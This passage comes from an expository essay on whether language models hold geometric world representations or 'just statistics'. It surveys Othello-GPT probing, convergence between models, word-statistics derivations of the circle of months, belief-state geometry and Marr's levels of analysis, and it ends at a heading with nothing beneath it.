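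Predicting an orbit also doesn't require the law of gravity. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the assumption that accurate prediction leads a network to learn the underlying law, but weaker evidence that the network has learned nothing about orbits beyond individual examples.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They assigned random labels to boards and trained each model on a small sample. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), their transformer scored 0.70, no better than one with no earlier training on Othello, which scored 0.71. When they retrained a model to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some wrong squares but still had the right set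 of legal moves.

This last result matters for the error test. If a mistake about a disc doesn't change the legal moves, the network may represent whatever determines those moves rather than the full board. The disjunction problem then has a practical answer, because training rewards only the distinctions that affect the next move.

These findings don't contradict the results of the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network may use an internal board to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task. Vafa and colleagues also trained their own models, and they report that the models' top moves were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT.

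### Correct outputs and disorganised insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised representations even when the output is correct. The paper calls a representation fractured when a network splits one piece of information into separate, redundant parts, and entangled when those parts affect behaviour that should be independent of them. For example, a network might count apples and coins by unrelated methods, and its count of coins might change when the text becomes more formal.

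Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same single image, some trained in the usual way and others produced by an open-ended evolutionary search. The conventionally trained networks were much more disorganised inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that tests that resemble the training data largely miss such flaws. A fractured representation could pass the readout test, and perhaps an intervention test on familiar inputs, but fail on new ones.

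It is unclear how far Kumar and colleagues' description of fracture applies to language models. A language model has to handle many related tasks, so it has more to gain from reusing its parts than a network that draws one picture. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses the same mechanism to add ordinary numbers and months, which is the opposite of fracture. Othello-GPT's local rules fit the description better, because the network seems to need different units for the same kind of capture in different places on the board.

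The table applies the four tests to the cases with a specific quantity to look for.

| Case | Readout | Intervention | Generality | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board in Othello-GPT, random games | Pass | Pass | Pass for new games and detours | Pass for errors that researchers caused |
| Board in one-layer Othello model | Pass | Fail | Untested | Untested |
| Board in Yuan and Søgaard's models | Indirect evidence | Untested | Untested | Untested |
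| Board in Vafa and colleagues' 2025 models | Partial | Untested | Fail on new tasks | Doubtful |
| Location, shortest-route model | Pass | Untested | Fail | Untested |
| Location, random-walk model | Pass | Untested | Partial | Untested |
| Force in the orbit model | Fail, even after further training | Untested | Fail | Untested |

### Agreement between separately trained models

If a shape were an accident of one training run, we wouldn't expect it to appear in another network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are becoming more alike. As image and language models grow, they increasingly place the same items close together and the same items far apart. Huh and colleagues propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

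One common measure compares two models by taking an item, such as a photo with a caption, and finding its ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation space. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. With 1,000 items, chance alone would give a score of about 1%.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. In contrast, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that trained language models were less similar to one another than untrained ones. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained models scored 0.864. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data.

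Untrained networks may have similar representations because random weights preserve much of the input's own pattern of similarities. Training could then make models less alike overall even as what they learn converges. Still, a high similarity score is not enough to show that models have learned the same thing. The same paper also found that the models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. If similarity came from a more accurate model of reality, we would expect representations to be more alike where the models' reasoning succeeded.

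Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, they argue that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, because larger models allow more of them.

Even if the agreement between models is real, it may come from their training data. Two people who read the same newspaper can give the same account of an event even if the newspaper got it wrong. Language models train on overlapping text, so agreement between them is weak evidence about the world. Agreement between a language model and an image model is better evidence, because they learn from different kinds of data. But the two kinds of data are not fully independent, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and captions link images to text.

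Similarity scores alone also don't pass any of the four tests, since they don't identify a quantity or show that either model uses it. Model stitching, a kind of intervention, comes closer to passing them. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer. If the combination works, the later layers can use what the other network computed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether two representation spaces are interchangeable.

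Stitching can't show whether the shared structure comes from the world or from the data, because the two usually agree. Common misconceptions are a better test because the texts mostly repeat a mistake. If models trained on those texts converge on the mistake, the texts explain their agreement. If they converge on the fact, other evidence in the texts must have outweighed the repetition.

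## How word statistics produce geometric structure

A model's training text can explain both its misconceptions and the shapes inside it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that the loop formed by the representations of the months follows from co-occurrence statistics, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other. They prove their results for word embeddings, which are much simpler than transformers because each word has one fixed vector. They then check whether the same shapes appear in a language model.

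### From word counts to vectors

Suppose we pick a word at random from a text and then a second word from within 16 words of it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of picking words i and j, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure their association as

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This measure is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that co-occur three times as often as chance. It always lies between −2 and 2 and is usually close to the pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), which is 1.10 in the second case.

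Word2vec, an embedding method from 2013, repeatedly moves the vectors of co-occurring words together and those of unrelated words apart. The dot products of the resulting vectors roughly reproduce the table of associations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) attributes this finding to Levy and Goldberg (2014) and applies a similar analysis to simplified models that predict the next token.

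A vocabulary of 25,000 words has a table with 25,000 rows, but word vectors usually have only a few hundred entries, so they can't reproduce every association. The best approximation keeps the table's strongest patterns, its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector gives one dimension of the embedding. To get a word's coordinate in that dimension, we scale the eigenvector to length 1 and multiply the word's entry by the square root of the eigenvalue.

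### Four seasons on a circle

An invented table for the four seasons is small enough to work out by hand:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Here a season's name co-occurs with itself three times as often as chance, with each adjacent season 1.5 times as often, and with the opposite season 1.1 times as often. The association depends only on how far apart the two seasons are in the year, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry.

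Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which is a cosine wave with one cycle per year. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The full result is (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The table has four eigenvectors in total:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Cycles per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 (cosine) |
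| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 | 1 (sine) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 | 2 |

The first eigenvector gives all four seasons the same coordinate, 0.69, so it doesn't separate them. The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points lie in calendar order on a circle of radius √(2 × 0.9 / 4) = 0.67. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

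Together, the four coordinates reproduce the table. For example, the dot product of winter and spring is 0.475 + 0 + 0 − 0.075 = 0.4.

The same thing happens with twelve months or 365 dates, because of the identity

cos(x + a) + cos(x − a) = 2 cos(a) cos(x)

For each date, multiplying a wave by the table adds up the wave's values at equal distances before and after that date, weighting the two values in each pair equally. By the identity, each pair adds up to a multiple of the wave's value at that date, so the wave keeps its shape. Translation symmetry on a cycle therefore makes the eigenvectors sines and cosines.

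The rate at which association fades with distance determines the size of each wave. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows, so the slowest waves are the largest. If it fell by a factor of 2.7 every three months, the wave with two cycles per year would be about 56% as large as the wave with one, and the wave with three would be about 39% as large. The two main dimensions then form a circle, and the rest add ripples to it.

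The most accurate way to fit a large table into a few dimensions is to keep its leading eigenvectors. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' explanation of the ripples in Claude's character-counting curve.

### Years and maps

The years from 1700 to 2020 don't form a cycle, but their associations also depend mainly on the interval between them. The eigenvectors are again waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the period. The slowest wave rises from low values for early years to high values for late ones. The next is high in the middle of the period and low at both ends. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an arch, and faster waves add ripples to it in further dimensions.

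This also explains why a linear probe can read a year from a curved arrangement. The probe needs a quantity that rises steadily with the year, which it can approximate by adding waves of different frequencies. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of a probe using k dimensions should fall at least as fast as 1/k as k grows. For places on a map, which vary in two directions, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√k.

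### Comparison with trained models

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Using only the counts, they estimated how quickly association fades, then predicted the curves from that rate. The predictions matched the waves' frequencies and relative sizes but usually missed the overall scale, because the real table has many negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the theory excludes.

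The same shapes appeared in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, when the prompt was "The month of the year is" followed by a month's name, or "In the year" followed by a number. For the 48 contiguous US states, a table based only on the distances between states predicted patterns that vary slowly across the map, and both the word embeddings and Gemma contained similar patterns.

Gemma's vectors also had patterns that the theory doesn't predict. The vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were alike because Gemma splits years into single digits. The strongest pattern among the states separated out two-token names, such as West Virginia, and was unrelated to location. The theory's match with Gemma is weaker evidence about causes than its match with the embeddings, because a transformer trains on a different objective and could produce a circle for other reasons.

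### Deleting the links between months

The researchers tested whether the loop comes from sentences that mention two months, such as "from March to April". The paper's abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but the researchers actually edited the table of associations. They set all 144 entries for pairs of months to 0, the value for unrelated words, and recalculated the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

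After the researchers deleted the associations between the months, the months' vectors still formed a loop in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the deleted associations. The researchers left "May", which is also a verb, out of the calculation of the main directions.

The rest of the vocabulary supplied the missing information. "December" and "January" both keep company with "ski", so their vectors are similar even if the two names never occur together. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, like the weather on the octopus's island. If t is the time of year and word i is most common at time tᵢ, then

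P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g describes how the word's frequency rises and falls around its peak. Suppose g is a cosine wave of height 0.8 for every seasonal word, and words depend on one another only through the time of year. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + 0.32 cos(2π (tᵢ − tⱼ))]

with time in years. Two words that peak together co-occur 32% more often than chance, and two that peak six months apart 32% less often. The probability depends only on the interval, so translation symmetry no longer has to be an assumption. It follows from the shared season.

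The formula also explains why the deletion had so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the deletion always affects 144 entries, so with thousands of seasonal words, the waves hardly change.

A smaller test supports this explanation. The researchers reduced the table to the twelve months and ten seasonal words, still without any links between months, and the months again formed a loop. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order.

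### Tracking a hidden state

Co-occurrence tables ignore word order, and a word's embedding stays the same throughout a text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues start from prediction instead and derive shapes that depend on the sequence so far.

They generate text with a hidden Markov process, which has a few hidden states and emits a token each time it moves from one state to the next. Let Tₓ(i, j) be the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the state but can calculate a probability b(i) for each one. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief, in a technical sense that implies no conviction. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

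b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) Tₓ(i, k)

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of emitting x and ending in state j. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. If all three states are equally likely at first and the first token is A, the belief depends on the columns of T for token A, which add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Those are also the new probabilities. Further tokens give:

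| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

(Some rows don't add up to 1 because of rounding.) The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order but have different beliefs, so the beliefs can't be computed from token counts alone.

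Three probabilities that sum to 1 specify a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner, and each further token maps those regions into still smaller ones. The points an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They then used linear regression to map its 64-number activation vectors to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in a plane within the representation space.

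A regression can sometimes produce an expected pattern that isn't in the data, so the researchers ran several controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

### Why prediction calls for beliefs

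Predicting later tokens can require remembering more than the next-token probabilities. Another process in the paper endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit, and the observer doesn't know where in the cycle the text starts. After "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", the text could be at either of two points in the cycle, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if the observer saw "10".

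For a network that reads one token at a time and keeps only a summary, this is close to a proof that the best predictor must track beliefs. The argument is less strict for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier tokens and could recalculate what it needs. The beliefs also do not have to be readable by a linear map. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts one of their processes perfectly without such a representation. The evidence that trained networks have one comes from experiments, not from the theory.

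The process emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Any two digits in its output are statistically independent, so every entry in a co-occurrence table would be 0 and the word-embedding theory would predict no shape. An observer of the output can nevertheless hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's hidden state, and the trained transformer represented these beliefs across several layers. Distances between the beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-token probabilities.

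These are all readout results. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or carries out Bayesian updates.

### Beliefs in larger models

A process with three states is much simpler than English. Two studies from 2026 narrow the gap by giving artificial sequences to ordinary language models.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly followed the same bell curve. The activation vectors traced one smooth curve as the researchers varied the distribution's mean, and another as they varied its standard deviation. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions soon centred on the new mean, but their spread widened and took about 300 numbers to return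 to normal, as we would expect from an observer who is temporarily unsure what has changed.

The researchers also tried moving a vector halfway from the average for 300 to the average for 700. Moving it along the straight line between them gave predictions that were far too spread out, while moving it along the curve kept the spread closer to the original. Softmax alone doesn't explain why the straight line fails. In a perfect bell curve, the score of a number n is proportional to −(n − mean)², plus a constant. The average of −(n − 300)² and −(n − 700)² is −(n − 500)² minus a constant, so averaging the scores would give an equally narrow curve around 500. The model's actual scores must differ from this ideal, perhaps for numbers far from the mean.

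*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also uses hidden Markov processes, testing Qwen3.5-9B on sequences from them without special training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs much better than random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the model's activation vectors predicted beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities did. The exception is plausible because Mess3's next-token probabilities already reflect differences between its beliefs.

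Evidence from natural text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. It found 13 candidates, but only a few predicted anything beyond what single features did. The paper calls these findings preliminary, partly because unrelated features can cover a triangular region by chance.

### The case for "nothing but statistics"

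On a deflationary reading, these derivations explain the geometric findings. If a table of word counts produces a circle of months, finding that circle in a transformer is not evidence of anything beyond word statistics.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applies this argument to maps and timelines. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activation vectors, with R² values of up to 0.91. They took this as evidence that the model learns more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz repeated the test with fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. Probes on these averages reached R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

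Much of the remaining gap came from ambiguous or multi-word names. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles matched the transformer Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. The transformers were better mainly at assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. None of the methods ordered places well within a country or people well within a century, as we would expect if places simply share vocabulary with their neighbours.

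Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish a representation of a property from fixed associations between words. He leaves causal experiments out of this conclusion, so it doesn't apply to interventions such as those on Othello-GPT.

### The case for recovered structure

Goodfire accepts the same derivation but concludes that training recovers the real-world cycle of months from traces of that cycle in text. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) likewise describes the times and places it finds in embeddings as "grounded information about the real world".

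The deletion test supports this reading in one respect. The embeddings filled in associations between months that were missing from the table, which copying its entries couldn't do. This was possible because the use of words such as "ski" and "beach" depends on the real seasons.

Other details show how closely the shapes follow the text, even where the text differs from the world. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. "May" sits off the circle of months because the word is also a verb.

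In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested the link between hidden variables and shapes by inventing a variable with eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Each state corresponded to one of eight unrelated directions. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged the model's activation vectors along the direction for the current state. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

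A linear map could partly recover the correct beliefs about the variable from this transformer's activation vectors, with an R² of 0.49. The average vectors for the eight states also seemed to form a ring, but Jerpelea points out that averaging can produce a ring by itself. Just after the variable moves, the vectors may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this would pull each state's average towards those of its neighbours.

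He therefore used only the tokens before the variable's first move. The ring disappeared from the two main directions, so he searched for any plane that contained one. Of the 2,520 possible orders of the states around a ring, the true order fitted best. In a comparison model trained on text from a variable that jumped freely between the states, the true order ranked in the middle.

The ring came from patterns in text, as a deflationist would say, and it was also a true fact about how the text arose, as a defender of recovered structure would say. The circle of seasons is likewise a property of the table of associations, just as a line's slope is a property of the points on it. A statistical model can therefore have geometric structure, and finding that structure doesn't show that the model goes beyond statistics. Real disagreements are about narrower questions, such as whether a network uses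 a shape, whether the shape adapts to the text at hand, and which statistics it comes from.

### Where pairs of words stop explaining

Gemma's representation of "May" depends on context in a way that a co-occurrence table does not capture. When the model was given only the name of the month, "May" lay off the circle in every layer. The distortion faded over successive layers when "May" followed "The month of the year is". Karkada and colleagues regard such effects of context as outside their theory.

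The training objective matters too. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network that compresses a record of which common words appear in a passage and then reconstructs it. When the network had few dimensions, the months formed a circle, because the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". With more dimensions, the directions for the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared, although the word statistics were the same. The Roman numerals were also in order at first, and they kept their arrangement for longer as dimensions were added.

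The same study trained networks on two tasks in which each pair of inputs appeared only once, so that no two inputs were correlated. In one, the network learned modular addition, where sums wrap around, and its vectors formed circles. In the other, it learned the direction from one US city to another (for example, Seattle is north-west of Denver). A probe then predicted the map positions of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98.

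| Dimensions available to the network | Accuracy on cities | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 98% | 100% |
| Only those that hold the coordinates or circles | 93% | 94% |
| All except those | 22% | 3% |

Both networks therefore relied on these shapes to do their tasks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes checking whether any given shape matches the way its items occur together. The circle of months does, but these circles and maps arise because computing an answer requires the values.

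The city task is less clear-cut than the addition task, because counts of how often each city occurs with each answer still contain some information. Seattle, for example, is north-west of most other cities. In modular addition, every number occurs with every answer equally often, so pairs contain no information. The regularity appears only in triples of two numbers and their sum.

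## What each description explains

A network that has learned modular addition is a program fitted to examples. It is also a procedure that turns points around circles, and a long series of multiplications on a chip. All these descriptions are correct, because they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, sorted the questions we can ask about any information-processing system into three levels:

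1. Computational: what does the system compute, and why?
2. Algorithmic: what procedure does it follow, and how does it represent the information it works on?
3. Implementation: what hardware carries out the procedure?

Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds up prices, because a customer should pay the same total whatever order the items come in. At the algorithmic level, it might add the digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level, it might use toothed wheels or transistors. Each level constrains the others only a little, since wheels and transistors can both carry digits, and a machine that adds can work in decimal or binary.

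### Where the two descriptions belong

Both descriptions include claims at more than one level. In the statistical description, the claim about fitting is at the computational level, and the claim about recall is about the model's algorithm.

Geometric claims also fall at different levels. Every layer moves points in a space, even in an untrained network, so this fact describes the machinery rather than what it has learned. It belongs at Marr's lowest level, which strictly concerns hardware, though people often put a network's matrices there too. The claim that Llama adds numbers using circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 is algorithmic. The derivation of the circle of months from word counts connects two levels, because it starts from what training rewards and predicts how a network will represent the months.

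Claims about a language model at different levels can both be true, though many arguments set them against each other. "It only predicts the next token" is about what the model computes, and "it keeps track of the Othello board" is about how it does so. Similarly, a cash register adds prices, and it carries digits to do so.

Two descriptions conflict only when they explain the same task at the same level. A model that outputs February as the month six months after August might have retrieved a memorised phrase or worked out the answer, and evidence for either explanation is evidence against the other. Two geometric accounts can also conflict. The model might rotate six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 to 8 and then convert 14 to February. Interventions on Llama favoured the second account.

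### Are neural networks already understood?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that experts already understand these systems. In their view, we know a network's structure because we designed and built it, and we also know its purpose and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate. They say that calling such a system a black box applies mysterianism, the idea that the human mind can't be understood, to a known mechanism. They consider this inappropriate at best and malicious at worst, because talk of mystery helps to sell "artificial intelligence".

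Guest and colleagues add that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", behaves in ways we can't predict or control, and that experts understand such systems anyway. Daniela Tafani, who circulated the preprint on an Italian mailing list, paraphrases them as also arguing that what we don't understand is the data and the processes in the world that produced it. On their view, fitting one logistic regression, or a billion, to a data set doesn't scientifically explain either.

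A description can fit a network's behaviour well without being a theory of it, and unpredictable behaviour doesn't show that a system is mysterious. In one respect, a network is easier to predict than a pendulum, since we can run it on a prompt and read off its probabilities. But running it doesn't give us a shorter description that we could use to predict how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried.

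The gap is at Marr's middle level, which describes the procedure a system follows. Engineers choose a network's structure and training objective, but training sets the weights, and nobody chooses the procedure those weights carry out. The details of that procedure can matter a great deal. For example, a lorry driver may know that a device finds routes, and even have its circuit diagram, without knowing whether it takes low bridges into account.

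Knowing how each unit works still leaves a huge range of procedures the network could be carrying out. One unit with an S-shaped activation function computes a logistic regression, which can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary. But a network with one hidden layer of enough such units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

Describing a network as compressed data has the same problem, because we can compress a file of sums into either a partial list of those sums or a program that adds.

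### A network with no unknown data

The small transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 are a good test of both positions. In the main example, the task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers knew the structure, the purpose, the exact target function and all the data, and the data did not depend on any unexplained part of the world.

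Early in training, the network answered the training pairs correctly but failed on most others. After much longer training, it answered nearly all pairs correctly. Its procedure had changed, but its structure, purpose, data and target function had not. None of the things Guest and colleagues list would have revealed the change or identified the new procedure as rotation, so the researchers had to examine the weights and activation vectors.

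The example also counts against mystery. Once found, the procedure was ordinary trigonometry. A learned procedure can therefore be unknown without being beyond explanation.

Even the target function of a language model is only partly known. Developers can write down the loss and list the training texts, but nobody can state the correct probability of each possible next token after an arbitrary prompt.

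A company that profits from making its product sound mysterious could still be right about what researchers know, so calling its claims marketing does little to show whether they are true.

Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, accepts that a language model is "just statistics" but calls the phrase misleading. Rivers are just water, and knowing this tells us almost nothing about a particular river. Gyges also predicts that the better optimised a network is, the less likely it is to have an explanation shorter than the network itself. Interpretability research depends on this being false, at least for the behaviours that matter. The addition network is an encouraging case, but it is very small.

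### Explaining by shape and explaining by parts

Most explanations of a network's procedure are mechanistic, meaning they identify the network's parts and what each one causes. Rabiza argues that this may not work for very large networks, where each part's behaviour depends on many others. He instead proposes explanations based on topological properties, using a standard from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. Suppose a network has a topological property F and an empirical property G, such as high accuracy. F explains G only if F answers the question someone is asking and G would have been different had F been different.

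A correlation alone doesn't meet this standard. A barometer often falls before a storm, but forcing its needle back up won't prevent the storm.

Rabiza uses "topological" broadly, for the pattern of connections in a graph (a set of dots joined by lines) as well as the holes and loops that mathematicians describe. The number of connections between two units in a network is topological in this sense, although it doesn't describe the shape of the data passing through them.

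Rabiza's simplest example comes from Olah. One class consists of the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, and the other of those from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with one sigmoid hidden unit (one with an S-shaped activation function, like tanh) can't separate the classes, but a network with two can. Rabiza concludes that the number of hidden units explains the failure.

This holds only for some designs. With a skip connection, a single ReLU unit can compute |x|, and a threshold at ½ then separates the classes. The explanation must therefore include the activation function and the missing skip connection as well as the number of units. Rabiza's generalisation that data in n dimensions require n + 1 hidden units is also too strong, because a flat boundary is enough for many data sets.

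His other cases vary widely in how well they support the claim that changing the structure would change the result:

| Structural property | Result to explain | Evidence that the result depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of hidden units | Failure to separate two classes | Mathematical proof, for certain designs |
| Links in a graph given to the network as input | A particular prediction | Researchers deleted links and ran the network again |
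| Image filters that form a loop | Accuracy on a new kind of image | Researchers imposed the loop and accuracy rose |
| Variation in path lengths, across 10,000 network designs | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Correlation, with a plausible reason |
| Loops among points on a face | The emotion a program recognises | Correlation |

Rabiza accepts that many such accounts are only candidate explanations. The image filters are among his best evidence. Gabrielsson and Carlsson found in 2019 that the filters in the first layer of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors, one for each angle. They fixed this loop in a network, trained the rest of the network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network did substantially better than networks with random filters or ordinary learned ones. Nobody tested the reverse by removing the loop from a network that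 had already learned it.

Even here, it is doubtful that topology explains the improvement. If we squash the loop so that most filters detect nearly vertical edges, it is still a loop, but the network may miss slanted edges. The improvement could instead come from covering all the angles evenly, which is a matter of geometry and of what each filter detects.

Topology is more convincing as an explanation of what a network can't do. From the linking number, we can tell why a narrow ReLU network fails to separate linked rings and whether more training might help. We couldn't tell either from a list of all the network's weights. But we need an explanation in terms of the model's parts to identify which attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku detect the end of a line, or to predict how the model will respond if we switch them off.

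Rabiza considers the two kinds of explanation complementary. His doubts about taking large networks apart are reasonable but not decisive, since researchers traced most of one stage of Llama's addition to 28 units. But such results explain only a small share of what any large model does.

### Predictions from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues used the statistical description to make a successful prediction without looking inside a model. ("Autoregression" here means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They predicted that a model trained to produce probable text would be more accurate when the correct answer is itself probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

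Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. If the cipher moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, "dbu" stands for "cat" and "udb" for "tca". The rule is equally easy to apply to both.

Bayes' rule shows where the difference could come from. For an encoded message m and a candidate answer a,

P(a | m) ∝ P(m | a) P(a)

A perfect decoder sets P(m | a) to 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so P(a), the probability of the answer as text, has no effect. Suppose instead that a slightly imperfect decoder gives 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to one similar wrong answer. The right answer then has a probability of 90% if the two are equally common as text, 99% if the right one is 20 times as common, and only 0.9 / (0.9 + 2), or 31%, if the wrong one is 20 times as common.

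The results fit the prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. The paper treats the argument as an example of analysis at Marr's computational level.

A system that only retrieved remembered text should almost never decode a sequence that nobody has written before, yet GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. It seems to have had a partly reliable decoding method and to have relied on what usually appears in text when that method left room for doubt. The finding is therefore good evidence that the training objective matters, but it doesn't support the recall claim.

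In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It wrote out intermediate steps before answering and was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded more than producing likely text. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer was probable. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of the effect in GPT-4 can't be used to estimate its size in current ones.

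### Predictions from the internal shape

Researchers have used geometric accounts to predict what happens when they change a particular state in a network. Those who altered Othello-GPT's internal board, or copied the result of a sum into Llama's month calculation, could say in advance how the output should change. They could not have predicted this from the probability of the text.

The argument from the training objective required no access to the weights and applies to many models and tasks, but it predicts only a tendency, not which messages GPT-4 will decode. The geometric accounts predict the specific effect of a specific change, but they require access to a model's activation vectors and a great deal of work on each behaviour. A geometric account of month arithmetic, for example, would not have led anyone to expect trouble with improbable ciphers.

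Explaining why "@@" disrupted line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku required both descriptions. The geometric description identified the attention heads responsible, and the statistical one, based on how the symbol is used in ordinary text, suggested why those heads respond to it.

### Auditing, control and unfamiliar inputs

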